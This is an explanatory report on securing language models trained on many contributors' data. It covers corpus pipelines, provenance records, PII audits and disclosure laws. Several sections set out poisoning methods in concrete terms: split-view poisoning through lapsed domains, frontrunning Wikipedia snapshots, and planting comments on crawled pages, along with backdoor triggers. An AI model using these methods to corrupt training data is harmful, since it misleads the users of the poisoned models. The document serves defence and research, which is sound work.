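# Securing language models trained on data from many users

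## Why data from many people is hard to secure

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word fragment should come next. It learns to do this from examples that people supply, such as web pages and their comments, forum threads, public code, conversations with chatbots, and users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. Any person or account whose text, conversation or rating ends up in the training data is a contributor, knowingly or not. Securing such a model means preventing it from disclosing what contributors wrote, and preventing contributors from changing its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Neither job is much like protecting an ordinary database, because training blends all the text into billions of numerical parameters, leaving no rows that someone could look up, correct or delete one at a time.

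### The path of a record

Commercial developers publish little about their data, so the best-documented pipelines belong to open projects. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every step in making Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the institute's Olmo 3 models.

The first step is to collect pages with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds. Common Crawl, a foundation that makes its archive free to use, supplies most of the web text in open corpora. The Olmo team used 104 of its snapshots, which run to the end of 2024. Software then extracts the readable text from each page and discards the HTML, including the markup that separated one commenter's words from the next commenter's, though user names may survive as plain text.

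Simple rules cut the initial 252.6 billion documents by 84.6%, to about 38.8 billion. They removed pages that came from blocklisted spam or adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English. None of these rules depends on who wrote a page or whether it is true.

Most of the remaining documents were duplicates. Deleting exact copies cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, cut it to 9.8 billion. A third pass removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving 9.7 billion documents. The team kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster of near-copies. This is a reasonable way to keep the data fresh, but it doesn't help tell an original from an altered copy.

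The team then put some repetition back. A classifier, a small program that sorts texts, scored every page by its resemblance to samples of good text, which included answers from a Reddit forum and real users' conversations with a chatbot. The score determined how often a page appeared in training. In the report's illustration, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. This repetition matters for secrecy because duplicated sequences are among those that attackers most easily recover from a model (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*).

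Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text in a corpus. The Olmo team pretrained on Dolma 3, a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (word fragments), then ran a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material. Nearly 6% of that material came from question-and-answer items that software had generated from Reddit data, so forum users' words can enter a model in rewritten form, with a much weaker link to the original post. Post-training is the last stage, in which the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, prefer some answers to others and use tools. The data sets are far smaller in this stage, and this is where a developer can use its own users' conversations and ratings.

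Some developers rely on earlier projects for some of these steps, which saves a lot of work but means they inherit any mistakes those projects made. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a pretraining mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of it from the web, assembled from four public sources. The developers relied on the filters that the earlier projects had run and added only three of their own. They didn't search for duplicates again, so near-copies shared by two of the sources stayed in.

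### How much people write, and how much of it corpora contain

Developers use strangers' text partly because there is so much of it. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) roughly estimates that a billion people who each write 300 words a day on an electronic device produce about 10^15 words in ten years. That is about a hundred times as many words as in the world's books, which the paper estimates at 10^13 (10^8 titles of 10^5 words each). The paper also says the users' output is a million times the size of English Wikipedia, but its own figure of 4 billion words for Wikipedia gives a ratio of 250,000.

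A published estimate supports this order of magnitude. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since updated) uses the reported statistics of large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. At the paper's rate of about 0.8 English words per token, that is 144 to 400 trillion words, compared with roughly 110 trillion a year on the simpler assumption. On a smaller scale, *Testimole-Conversational* (2026) describes a collection of Italian forum and Usenet posts from 1996 to 2024 that contains almost 30 billion words, about seven times the earlier estimate for English Wikipedia.

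Volume alone is a weaker reason to train on web text than it looks, though. Dolma 3's training mix contains less than 5 trillion words, so by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' figures, the world's books would fill it twice if a developer could obtain them all and had the right to use them. Crawlers also can't reach much of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web holds about 3,100 trillion tokens and the part that search engines index holds about 510 trillion, with a wide margin of error on the second figure. A stronger reason to use web text is that it can produce better models. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on carefully filtered web data outperformed those trained on hand-picked collections. Switching to books wouldn't remove the problem either, since El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that most books are also unverified and many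 contain propaganda or outdated medical advice.

But the supply of public text is limited. Villalobos and colleagues project that, if the trends they extrapolate continue, training sets will be as large as the usable stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They name non-public data as one way around the shortage, so a shortage would give developers a motive to consider training on their own users' conversations.

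The usual historical example of what goes into a language model is PaLM, which Google presented in 2022. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that its training data was 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), a study of PaLM's ability to translate, gives the same shares and puts the conversations at more than 900 billion tokens, about four-fifths of them in English.

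Dolma 3's training mix has no separate category for social media or forums. Common Crawl pages make up 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, public code 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04%. Ordinary users' writing is included in the web pages, and its share depends on the quality filter. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens by format, then examined what two popular filters would select from it. FineWeb-Edu favours pages with educational value, and the DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference set of mostly chatbot conversations. The table gives percentages of tokens, and the last row is a simple sum.

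| Format | Cleaned corpus | FineWeb-Edu selection | DCLM selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| All four | 33.9 | 22.0 | 42.2 |

A choice that developers make to improve test scores can therefore nearly double or halve the share of text from private individuals. Dolma 3's classifier follows the DCLM recipe, so its web portion may be closer to the last column. This is a guess, because the Olmo team sorted pages only by topic and published no figure for comments or forums.

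### Secrecy and integrity

Training a model on data from many people puts both secrecy and integrity at risk. Secrecy fails when the model reveals something it learned about people. It may output a stored training record, such as a forum post with someone's phone number, or its responses may let an outsider work out that a particular record was in the training data. Integrity fails when somebody's text steers what the model does. This usually happens through poisoning, which means placing records in the training data to change the trained model. The change may affect the model's responses to all inputs, or it may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

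In a secrecy failure, the attacker is a user of the finished model, and the victim is a contributor or somebody the contributor mentioned. In a poisoning attack, a contributor attacks the model's users. A defence against one can be useless against the other. For example, deleting every phone number from a corpus does not remove a planted falsehood.

Both failures can begin at any stage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the typical weaknesses at collection as personal information, duplicated text, malicious documents and poor records of where the data came from. At pretraining, they list memorised rare strings and backdoor triggers, and at post-training, poisoned instructions and unsafe preference data. They warn that using the single word "poisoning" hides these differences. For example, someone who can edit a public web page has different powers from someone who can submit ratings to a chatbot,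 and the developer has different ways to check on each.

### Hostile records and careless ones

Training data can be corrupted by accident as well as by attack. In 2025 scientists noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in published papers, which sounds technical but means nothing. According to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*, it may come from a 1959 article on bacterial cell walls, printed in parallel columns, where software read straight across the gap and joined two unrelated lines. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to AI training data and called it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. It probably entered the models through Common Crawl, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, and it has appeared in the output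 of models from more than one company. Each step in this account is probable but unproven. If the account is right, a text-extraction error accidentally put a false scientific term into several commercial systems.

*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats low-quality data as a risk in its own right, alongside poisoning. Noisy or incomplete data can lead a model to invent facts, and unbalanced data can bias it. A joint information sheet from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies also covers maliciously modified data separately from data drift, in which incoming data gradually becomes less like the data a system learned from.

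A false sentence has the same effect on a model's parameters whether its writer was lying or careless. But careless errors don't change in response to a better filter, so a developer can sample the corpus to measure how common they are and expect the figure to hold. A hostile contributor, however, can read about the new filter and write something else. Hostile records also tend to push the model in one direction, while honest mistakes push it at least partly in different directions. A filter's success on ordinary web errors is therefore weak evidence that it would work against an attacker.

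### Three properties that make defence hard

Nobody has verified the people who wrote the training data. In a 200-billion-token sample, Wettig and colleagues found 18,500 site names with more than a thousand documents each and another 14.7 million with fewer. A team could look into the large sites one by one, but it could hardly do the same for the rest. Knowing the site also doesn't identify the writer. Forum threads in *Testimole-Conversational* have 18.5 posts on average, so one document can easily have a dozen authors, any of whom may have opened an account to tamper with the training data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

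Honest contributors also differ greatly from one another. Most people describe what is in a photograph in much the same way, so a wrong label stands out, but they complete "my name is" or "vaccines are" in different ways, and there is no single correct completion to compare the others with. People's styles are distinct enough that researchers can often guess who wrote a message from the writing alone. This variety threatens secrecy, because the model can learn to associate particular people with what they write, and integrity, because a hostile contributor can look like one more unusual person. The problem is worse because most people supply very little text, so even a consistent writer's sample may look erratic.

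El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard this variety as the root of the problem. Theorists have proved that learning can withstand poisoning if the honest contributors all write as if drawing from one common source, each supply plenty of text, and form a majority, because the honest records then agree and outnumber the others. The data would also be easier to keep private under these conditions, since removing one person would hardly change the result. Language data badly violates the first two assumptions, and nothing guarantees the third. They also argue that no large model can be both highly accurate and strongly secure, a claim that rests on theorems about averages.

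The last property, which affects only secrecy, is that sensitive facts about one person appear in other people's text. Parents discuss a child's illness by email, a stranger posts somebody's home address, or an employee describes an employer's unreleased product on a forum. The person at risk may have contributed nothing. If she asks the developer to delete everything she wrote, the facts remain in other people's text, perhaps in twenty phrasings that no search for duplicates would match. A guarantee that limits what the model reveals about each contributor's records has the same gap, because it protects contributors but not the people they write about.

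### An invented developer

Suppose a hypothetical company holds one billion documents (web pages with their comments, forum posts and public code) and one million conversations between its chatbot and its users. It plans to use the documents for pretraining and might use the conversations for post-training. If the documents average about 840 tokens, as web pages in Dolma 3's pool do, they total about 840 billion tokens. That is much less than the 5.93 trillion in the Olmo mix, but still far more than anyone can inspect.

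The company usually knows each document's address and crawl date. It knows which account each conversation came from, so it can tell when a thousand conversations come from the same account. If one document in a million were hostile, the corpus would contain a thousand of them. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each document would need about 1,500 working years to check the whole corpus. Ten reviewers could read every conversation within a year, at a minute each, but they would be reading things that users may have told nobody else.

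## Choosing sources and recording where the data came from

A team that trains a language model has to decide which sources to use and what to record about each piece of text it collects. The second decision is easy to neglect because a missing detail causes no trouble until the team needs it. A year later, the team may learn that a stranger had taken over a website, or a forum member may ask it to delete everything she posted. It can find the affected text only if it began recording the text's provenance when the text arrived. Provenance covers where the text came from, who wrote it, when the team collected it and how anyone changed it afterwards.

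A useful entry for a web page or a post holds the address, the time of collection, the account that posted the text, the licence, a cryptographic hash and a list of every later change. The hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte fingerprints, so the invented company could store those for its billion documents in 32 gigabytes.

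Licences are harder to record correctly, partly because the person who uploads a data set to a sharing site often isn't the person who made it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text data sets back to their origins and found that, on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%. A team that copies the licence field from such a site will often end up with no licence or the wrong one. There is little reason to expect fields that don't lead to lawsuits, such as collection dates, to be recorded any better.

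### Who writes, who checks and what a team can trace

The four main kinds of source differ in all three respects.

| Source | Who can write into it | Who checks the text | What a team can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web crawl | Anyone who owns a site, buys a lapsed one or can comment on one | Nobody, for the crawl as a whole | Page address and crawl date |
| Licensed platform data | Anyone with an account | The platform's moderators | Account and posting time, plus edits and deletions if the contract includes them |
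| Public code | Anyone, in their own project; approved contributors, in someone else's | Maintainers of active projects; often nobody elsewhere | The full history of changes, though the names on it may be false |
| Text bought from contractors | People whom a supplier hired | The supplier's reviewers and the developer's | The worker, the task and the instructions |

The sources lower in the table are generally easier to trace, but contractors write far less text than a crawler can copy, which makes the standard official advice hard to follow. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *AI Data Security*, which tells organisations to use only authoritative sources "to the extent possible". A developer who followed this advice strictly would have to give up most of a corpus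 like Dolma 3, which comes largely from Common Crawl.

A less strict alternative is to score each source for trustworthiness. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists signals that a team could use, including citation counts and institutional affiliation. These work for a journal article, but a person who answers questions on a plumbing forum has neither, however good their answers are. A team that relied on such scores would lose much of the ordinary writing it wanted from the web. It seems more sensible to vary the standard by training stage, requiring named writers for the small post-training sets and accepting weaker records for pretraining.

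Public code has better records than most text. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, identifies every version of a project by a hash. But programmers can enter any author name, and an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish under that trusted name.

### Pages that change after a data set lists them

Many large image data sets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the people who compile them can't afford to store the images or lack the right to distribute them. Anyone who trains on such a list has to download the images, perhaps years later, when an address may hold something else. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this delay. They called the attack split-view poisoning, because the people who compile the list and those who later download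 from it see different content.

The attack relies on lapsed domain names. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain, anybody can register it and serve new images from the old addresses. The captions don't change, because they are part of the published list. Carlini and colleagues found that 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million, were on expired domains. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the set, about 40,000 images, for less than $60 a year. Older lists were more exposed, but an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of the images in COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to compile, on the day of its release.

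To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten data sets, logged the requests that arrived, and answered them only with error messages. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own machines by replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and training an image-recognition model on the result. The model misclassified the image they had targeted in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make a safety filter label an innocent picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers also checked two data sets for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

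Hashes stop this attack completely if the compiler computes one for each file before any attacker tampers with it and the downloader discards every file that doesn't match. But legitimate sites also change their files, for example when they resize or compress an image. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Conceptual Captions, which had 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched the original hash. Strict checking would therefore discard about 62% of the surviving images, though nearly all of these had almost certainly changed for harmless reasons. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small visual changes, would keep many of them, but an attacker can craft a malicious image that still matches.

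Adoption of hashes has been partial. After the researchers contacted the compilers, six data sets began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images, and img2dataset, the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests in the study, added an option to check them. But three data sets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Publishing hashes also isn't enough if download tools don't check them. Two older sets of face images already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

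These figures come from image datasets, and text corpora are less exposed. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so every team that downloads a given snapshot should receive the same text, even if the sites have since changed. The risk returns if a team revisits the old addresses to get cleaner or newer copies. Storing pages also doesn't protect against an attacker who bought a lapsed domain before the crawl, because the archive would contain the attacker's page.

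### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site and offers complete copies for download instead. It makes these copies on a fixed schedule, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a copy preserves whatever was on the page when it was copied. An attacker who knows when that will happen can edit the page just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues called frontrunning.

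It was easy to predict when each article would be copied. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the start time. Each article was therefore copied about as long after the start as in the previous snapshot. The researchers' predictions were mostly right to within half an hour. Allowing for further uncertainty about the true times, they estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the snapshot on average. About 32% of corrections took longer than an hour. After balancing the risk of editing too late against the risk of an early correction, they calculated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

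The 6.5% figure is not a forecast, because the researchers worked entirely from past records and made no edits. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would block an account long before it reached that scale. But an attacker targeting only twenty articles wouldn't need that scale and could try each one more than once. Smaller editions were often more exposed. Of 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English, and estimates across all 35 ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

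One remedy is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place throughout the snapshot. If moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, about 90% of articles are protected (1 − 2.5/24). The other remedy is to hold the finished copy for a while and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, moderators had reversed about half of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so waiting a day would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Neither remedy works against an edit that looks reasonable to a human moderator, and both are weaker on pages that few people watch.

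It is unclear whether Wikipedia has adopted either remedy. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The NSA guidance from May 2025 still described the snapshots as happening at known times and recommended the same two remedies, but it drew on the 2023 paper, and its writers may not have checked for changes.

A developer can apply the same principle to web pages by making an attacker keep control for longer. For example, it could keep only passages that appear in two crawls a month apart. As with hashes, this would lose pages that had changed for honest reasons, and it would still admit a planted comment that nobody removed. The Olmo team kept the most recent copy from each cluster of near-duplicates, which has the opposite effect because it favours the version that moderators have had the least time to correct.

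### Strangers' text on a trusted page

A newspaper's web page can have a known publisher, a stable address and a matching hash, and still include comments written by strangers. A team that admits pages by site name trusts those comments as much as the newspaper's own text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and detected comment systems on 3.4%. User comments were generally in the part of the page that crawlers copy, and the researchers estimate that a small share of planted comments would survive extraction and filtering. Advertisements, which also come from third parties, are a poor route into a corpus because their content didn't appear in the scraped text.

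Graf and colleagues point out that comments matter more than Wikipedia edits for a large English corpus, because so few of the corpus's documents come from Wikipedia. An attacker who posts comments widely doesn't need to know which pages a developer will use or when the crawler will visit.

The obvious fix is to record where each comment came from, not only each page. The team would have to save the boundaries between comments, and any user names and timestamps, before extraction strips out the HTML. It could instead delete all comments, but it would lose a substantial share of the text that some quality filters favour.

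For crawled data, the NSA guidance instead recommends consensus, which means trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This suits the guidance's example of a captioned image, because many sites may show the same picture with similar words. It suits forum posts badly, because an honest post normally appears once, in one person's phrasing, while someone who runs automated accounts can paste the same claim on a thousand pages. It also conflicts with deduplication, which removes the repeated passages that the consensus method relies on as evidence.

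Even perfect provenance for every comment wouldn't show that the comments were honest. A hash shows that nobody has altered a text since the team computed the hash, and a digital signature ties the text to whoever holds a certain key. If that person lied, or somebody stole the key, both checks still pass. The NSA guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed labels that travel with a file and list its origin and edits, but notes that such a label alone doesn't show whether the content is true.

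### Protecting the record itself

An intruder who can rewrite the provenance database can hide the evidence of a poisoned file. The NSA guidance therefore recommends an append-only ledger, where staff can add entries but can't alter old ones. Whoever changes a piece of data signs the new version, and the team stores it as a separate entry. Before each training run, the team verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team stops the run and audits the whole database.

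This arrangement can conflict with deletion requests, and the guidance notes that an organisation may need to remove old material. The team could delete a post and keep only its hash. But if the post was short, anyone who can guess its wording can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

The guidance also advises developers to consider requiring a formal certificate from their suppliers, stating that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier can sign it in good faith and still pass on text that nobody has recognised as hostile. The guidance offers no precise method for filtering web data and calls the work "a best-effort endeavor". It recommends that organisations without the resources to check crawled data avoid it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide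 for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. Giving up web data may be realistic for these organisations, but it probably isn't for a company that wants to build a general-purpose model.

### A breach at a supplier of human-written data

Text from hired experts has the clearest provenance of the four kinds, but only because the supplier keeps detailed files on its workers, and thieves want those files. Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026, it confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through LiteLLM,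 an open-source package that developers use to connect their software to language models.

The size of the loss is less certain. The Next Web (2026), citing court filings and the hackers' own claims, puts it at about four terabytes, including three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, and possibly the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* notes that Mercor had not validated the hackers' figure, and treats as confirmed only that the attack happened, that Mercor contained it and that at least one large client paused its work. OpenAI continued its projects while investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. By late April at least seven class-action lawsuits were under way, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach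 Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor.

These reports describe stolen data, but an intruder who can copy a supplier's files may also be able to edit them. If the developer first hashes the files on delivery, the hash will match the altered version. To detect such edits, each worker or reviewer would have to sign the text when they write it, with keys the intruder couldn't reach. A developer could also ask its suppliers to store identity documents separately from the training text, so that one break-in doesn't expose both.

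### What the law makes developers disclose

Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their sources. One, the European Union's AI Act, obliges providers of general-purpose models to release a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets what the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline" for this summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the template is a six-page form covering public and private data sets, crawled sites, user data and synthetic text. It requires less detail about licensed data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Providers have until August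 2027 to comply for models released before the duty began.

Developers were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI and Google had offered only very brief descriptions of the data behind their new models. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026. In the week that enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Later that month, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries and 46 models that still lacked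 one.

The summaries give little detail. The lab, which is based at Trinity College Dublin, grades them by its own method and gave D+ for usefulness to every summary it had assessed from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Pleias, a small developer of open models, received A+, so the form can be filled in well. In August the lab found that most providers named Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they had used, and that no provider listed the sites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. For security this is the most damaging omission, because if researchers discover that a site was hostile during a particular crawl, outsiders can't work out which models were trained on its content.

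California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires even less. Developers of generative AI for public use in the state must publish "high-level" information about their training data. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law neither defines that term nor provides a compliance mechanism. The law may also cover companies that materially modify someone else's model, and Goodwin (2026) advises them to check whether it does.

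OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published some form of disclosure by the deadline in California's training data law, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic did not describe individual data sets. The Institute for Law & AI found OpenAI's filing particularly general. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law. A federal judge refused to block enforcement, according to *California's Data Transparency Law*, a guide from AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications.

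More disclosure would carry some risk. Split-view poisoning works because the attacker can read the list of addresses in advance and buy any domains that have lapsed. But naming the past Common Crawl snapshots a developer used helps an attacker very little, because nobody can alter pages that are already archived. An attacker who spreads comments across the web doesn't need a list of addresses.

### The record of one forum post

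Suppose the invented company has crawled a home heating forum where one member recommends a brand of boiler valve. A careful record of the post might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Address | Thread page, post 6 of 18 |
| Written; last edited | 2 May 2019; 9 March 2025 |
| Collected | 14 March 2025 |
| Account | A code that stands for the user name on this forum |
| Licence | The forum's terms of use, as saved on 14 March 2025 |
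| Hashes | One for the page, one for the extracted post, one for the masked version |
| Later changes | Software masked a phone number on 3 April 2025 |
| Use | First pretraining run, five repetitions |

In 2027 somebody tells the company that its chatbot recommends the valve and that the valve is dangerous. Staff can confirm from the record that the stored post is the one they collected, apart from the masked phone number. They can also see that someone edited it five days before the crawl, almost six years after it first appeared, which is a reason to look closer. If an earlier Common Crawl snapshot includes the thread, they can compare the two versions to see what changed. They can also find everything else the account posted on that forum and list the models that trained on the post. If the member asks the company to delete her writing, staff can use the same fields to find it.

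Staff can't tell from the record who was using the account on 9 March 2025, or whether one person runs the twelve other accounts that praise the valve. They also can't use it to find the members who repeated the advice in their own words on other sites. The record doesn't show whether this post caused the chatbot's recommendation, which staff could only investigate by running tests on the model. It also doesn't help them decide whether the valve is dangerous.

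These records also need protection. A thief who stole a table linking each account to all its posts, across a billion documents, would learn far more about a person than from any single thread. The company can limit the damage by giving the same user name a different code on each forum, so that a thief can't link the profiles by code alone. But then the company can't link them that way either when it wants to check whether one person has been promoting the valve on several forums at once.

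## Finding and removing personal data and secrets

After choosing its sources, a team still has to deal with the private material in them. Much of it is on ordinary pages the team would otherwise want to keep, such as a forum post with a plumber's mobile number or a code sample with a working password. If this material stays in the training data, the model may memorise it, which means storing a training record closely enough that someone can later reproduce or detect it.

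### What counts as sensitive

The easiest items to define are identifiers, such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and passport numbers. Passwords and access keys (strings that let a program log in to an online service) are also sensitive, even when they reveal nothing about a person. Health and financial details become sensitive when a reader can tell who they are about.

Privacy laws differ in what they protect. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that the EU's data protection law (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public, and gives extra protection to information about health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves, so a public forum post can be protected in the EU but exempt in California.

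Some facts identify a person only in combination. A job title, a city and a graduation year each fit thousands of people. To confirm that résumés in a data set belonged to real people, Hong and colleagues looked for online profiles with the same name and at least three matching details of this kind. They found matches for 168 résumés, and someone with worse intentions could use the same method.

### What audits have found

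Those résumés came from DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from Common Crawl snapshots. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million samples. They used software to read text inside the images, ran keyword searches and an automatic detector, and checked the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US Social Security numbers.

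A more careful count of the résumés began with a keyword search, which found 3,770 candidates. Of these, 3,634 could still be downloaded, and 805 were legible and not obviously fake. Among those, 168 matched a public profile, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the full set, allowing for sampling error. The true number is probably higher, because the keywords missed some résumés and some real applicants have no public profile. Text corpora don't include scanned documents, but many draw on the same crawl.

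For text, the best counts come from the Pile, an open corpus of 383 billion tokens. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched all of it with pattern rules, checked 250 detections of each type by hand, and used the results to estimate how many of all the detections were real. The last column below is calculated by division.

| Type | Detections | Estimated real items | Share real |
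|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses (which identify a device on a network) | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| The same, with country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

The table omits items the rules missed. Measuring how many they missed would have required people to read whole documents, and hiring enough readers would have exposed the private data to more strangers. Models can reproduce some of this data. When the researchers gave Pythia-6.9b, a model trained on the Pile, the text that preceded each of 483 confirmed items, it completed 13.6% of them exactly.

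Access keys are easier to verify because software can test whether they work. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of the December 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, which covers 2.67 billion pages. The scanner, made by Leon's employer, Truffle Security, counted a key or password only if it still worked. It found 11,908 on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. The total number of exposed credentials is higher, because the count excludes expired keys and any that the scanner couldn't test.

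Despite the title, the scan covered Common Crawl's raw pages, not any company's training set. Many of the keys were in HTML forms and JavaScript, which developers mostly discard when they extract readable text, so fewer keys would reach a web corpus like Dolma 3. This accidental protection doesn't extend to public code that a team also collects, because the team keeps that code.

Facts about health or crime are much harder to count. In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) searched 2.61 million Japanese web texts for facts that Japanese law specially protects, such as a named person's medical history, disability or criminal record. They identified 1,216 texts, about one in 2,100. People who checked 954 of these agreed with the label about 90% of the time. The method started from texts that contain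 a name, so it missed people who could be identified only in other ways.

### How detectors work

The oldest method is the pattern rule, which describes the shape of a string, such as some characters, an @ sign and a domain name. A program scans the text for matches and applies further tests to each. Subramani and colleagues' phone rules reject numbers with an impossible area code, well-known placeholders such as 123-456-7890, and numbers near words that suggest a part number or a book's ISBN. Pattern rules are fast enough for a whole corpus, but a string can match the shape without being personal data. For example, 2147483647 has ten digits and begins with a Dallas area code, but it appears throughout computer code because it is the largest number that a common storage format can hold.

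A trained entity recogniser also uses the surrounding words. People label names, places and other items in sample sentences, and a small neural network learns from these samples to label new text. It can learn that "Rose" is a person in "Rose rang this morning" and a flower in "the rose died". Presidio, the free Microsoft tool that Hong and colleagues used, combines a recogniser with pattern rules.

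The third method is to give a large language model a definition of each category and ask it to list the matching items. This can catch descriptions that follow no fixed pattern, but it needs far more computation. Even much smaller neural networks are slow on very large datasets. Minamoto and colleagues estimated that a simple word-frequency classifier could process 184 million Japanese texts in under a day on eight processor cores, while a modest neural network would need more than a month on eight graphics chips. They hadn't optimised either program.

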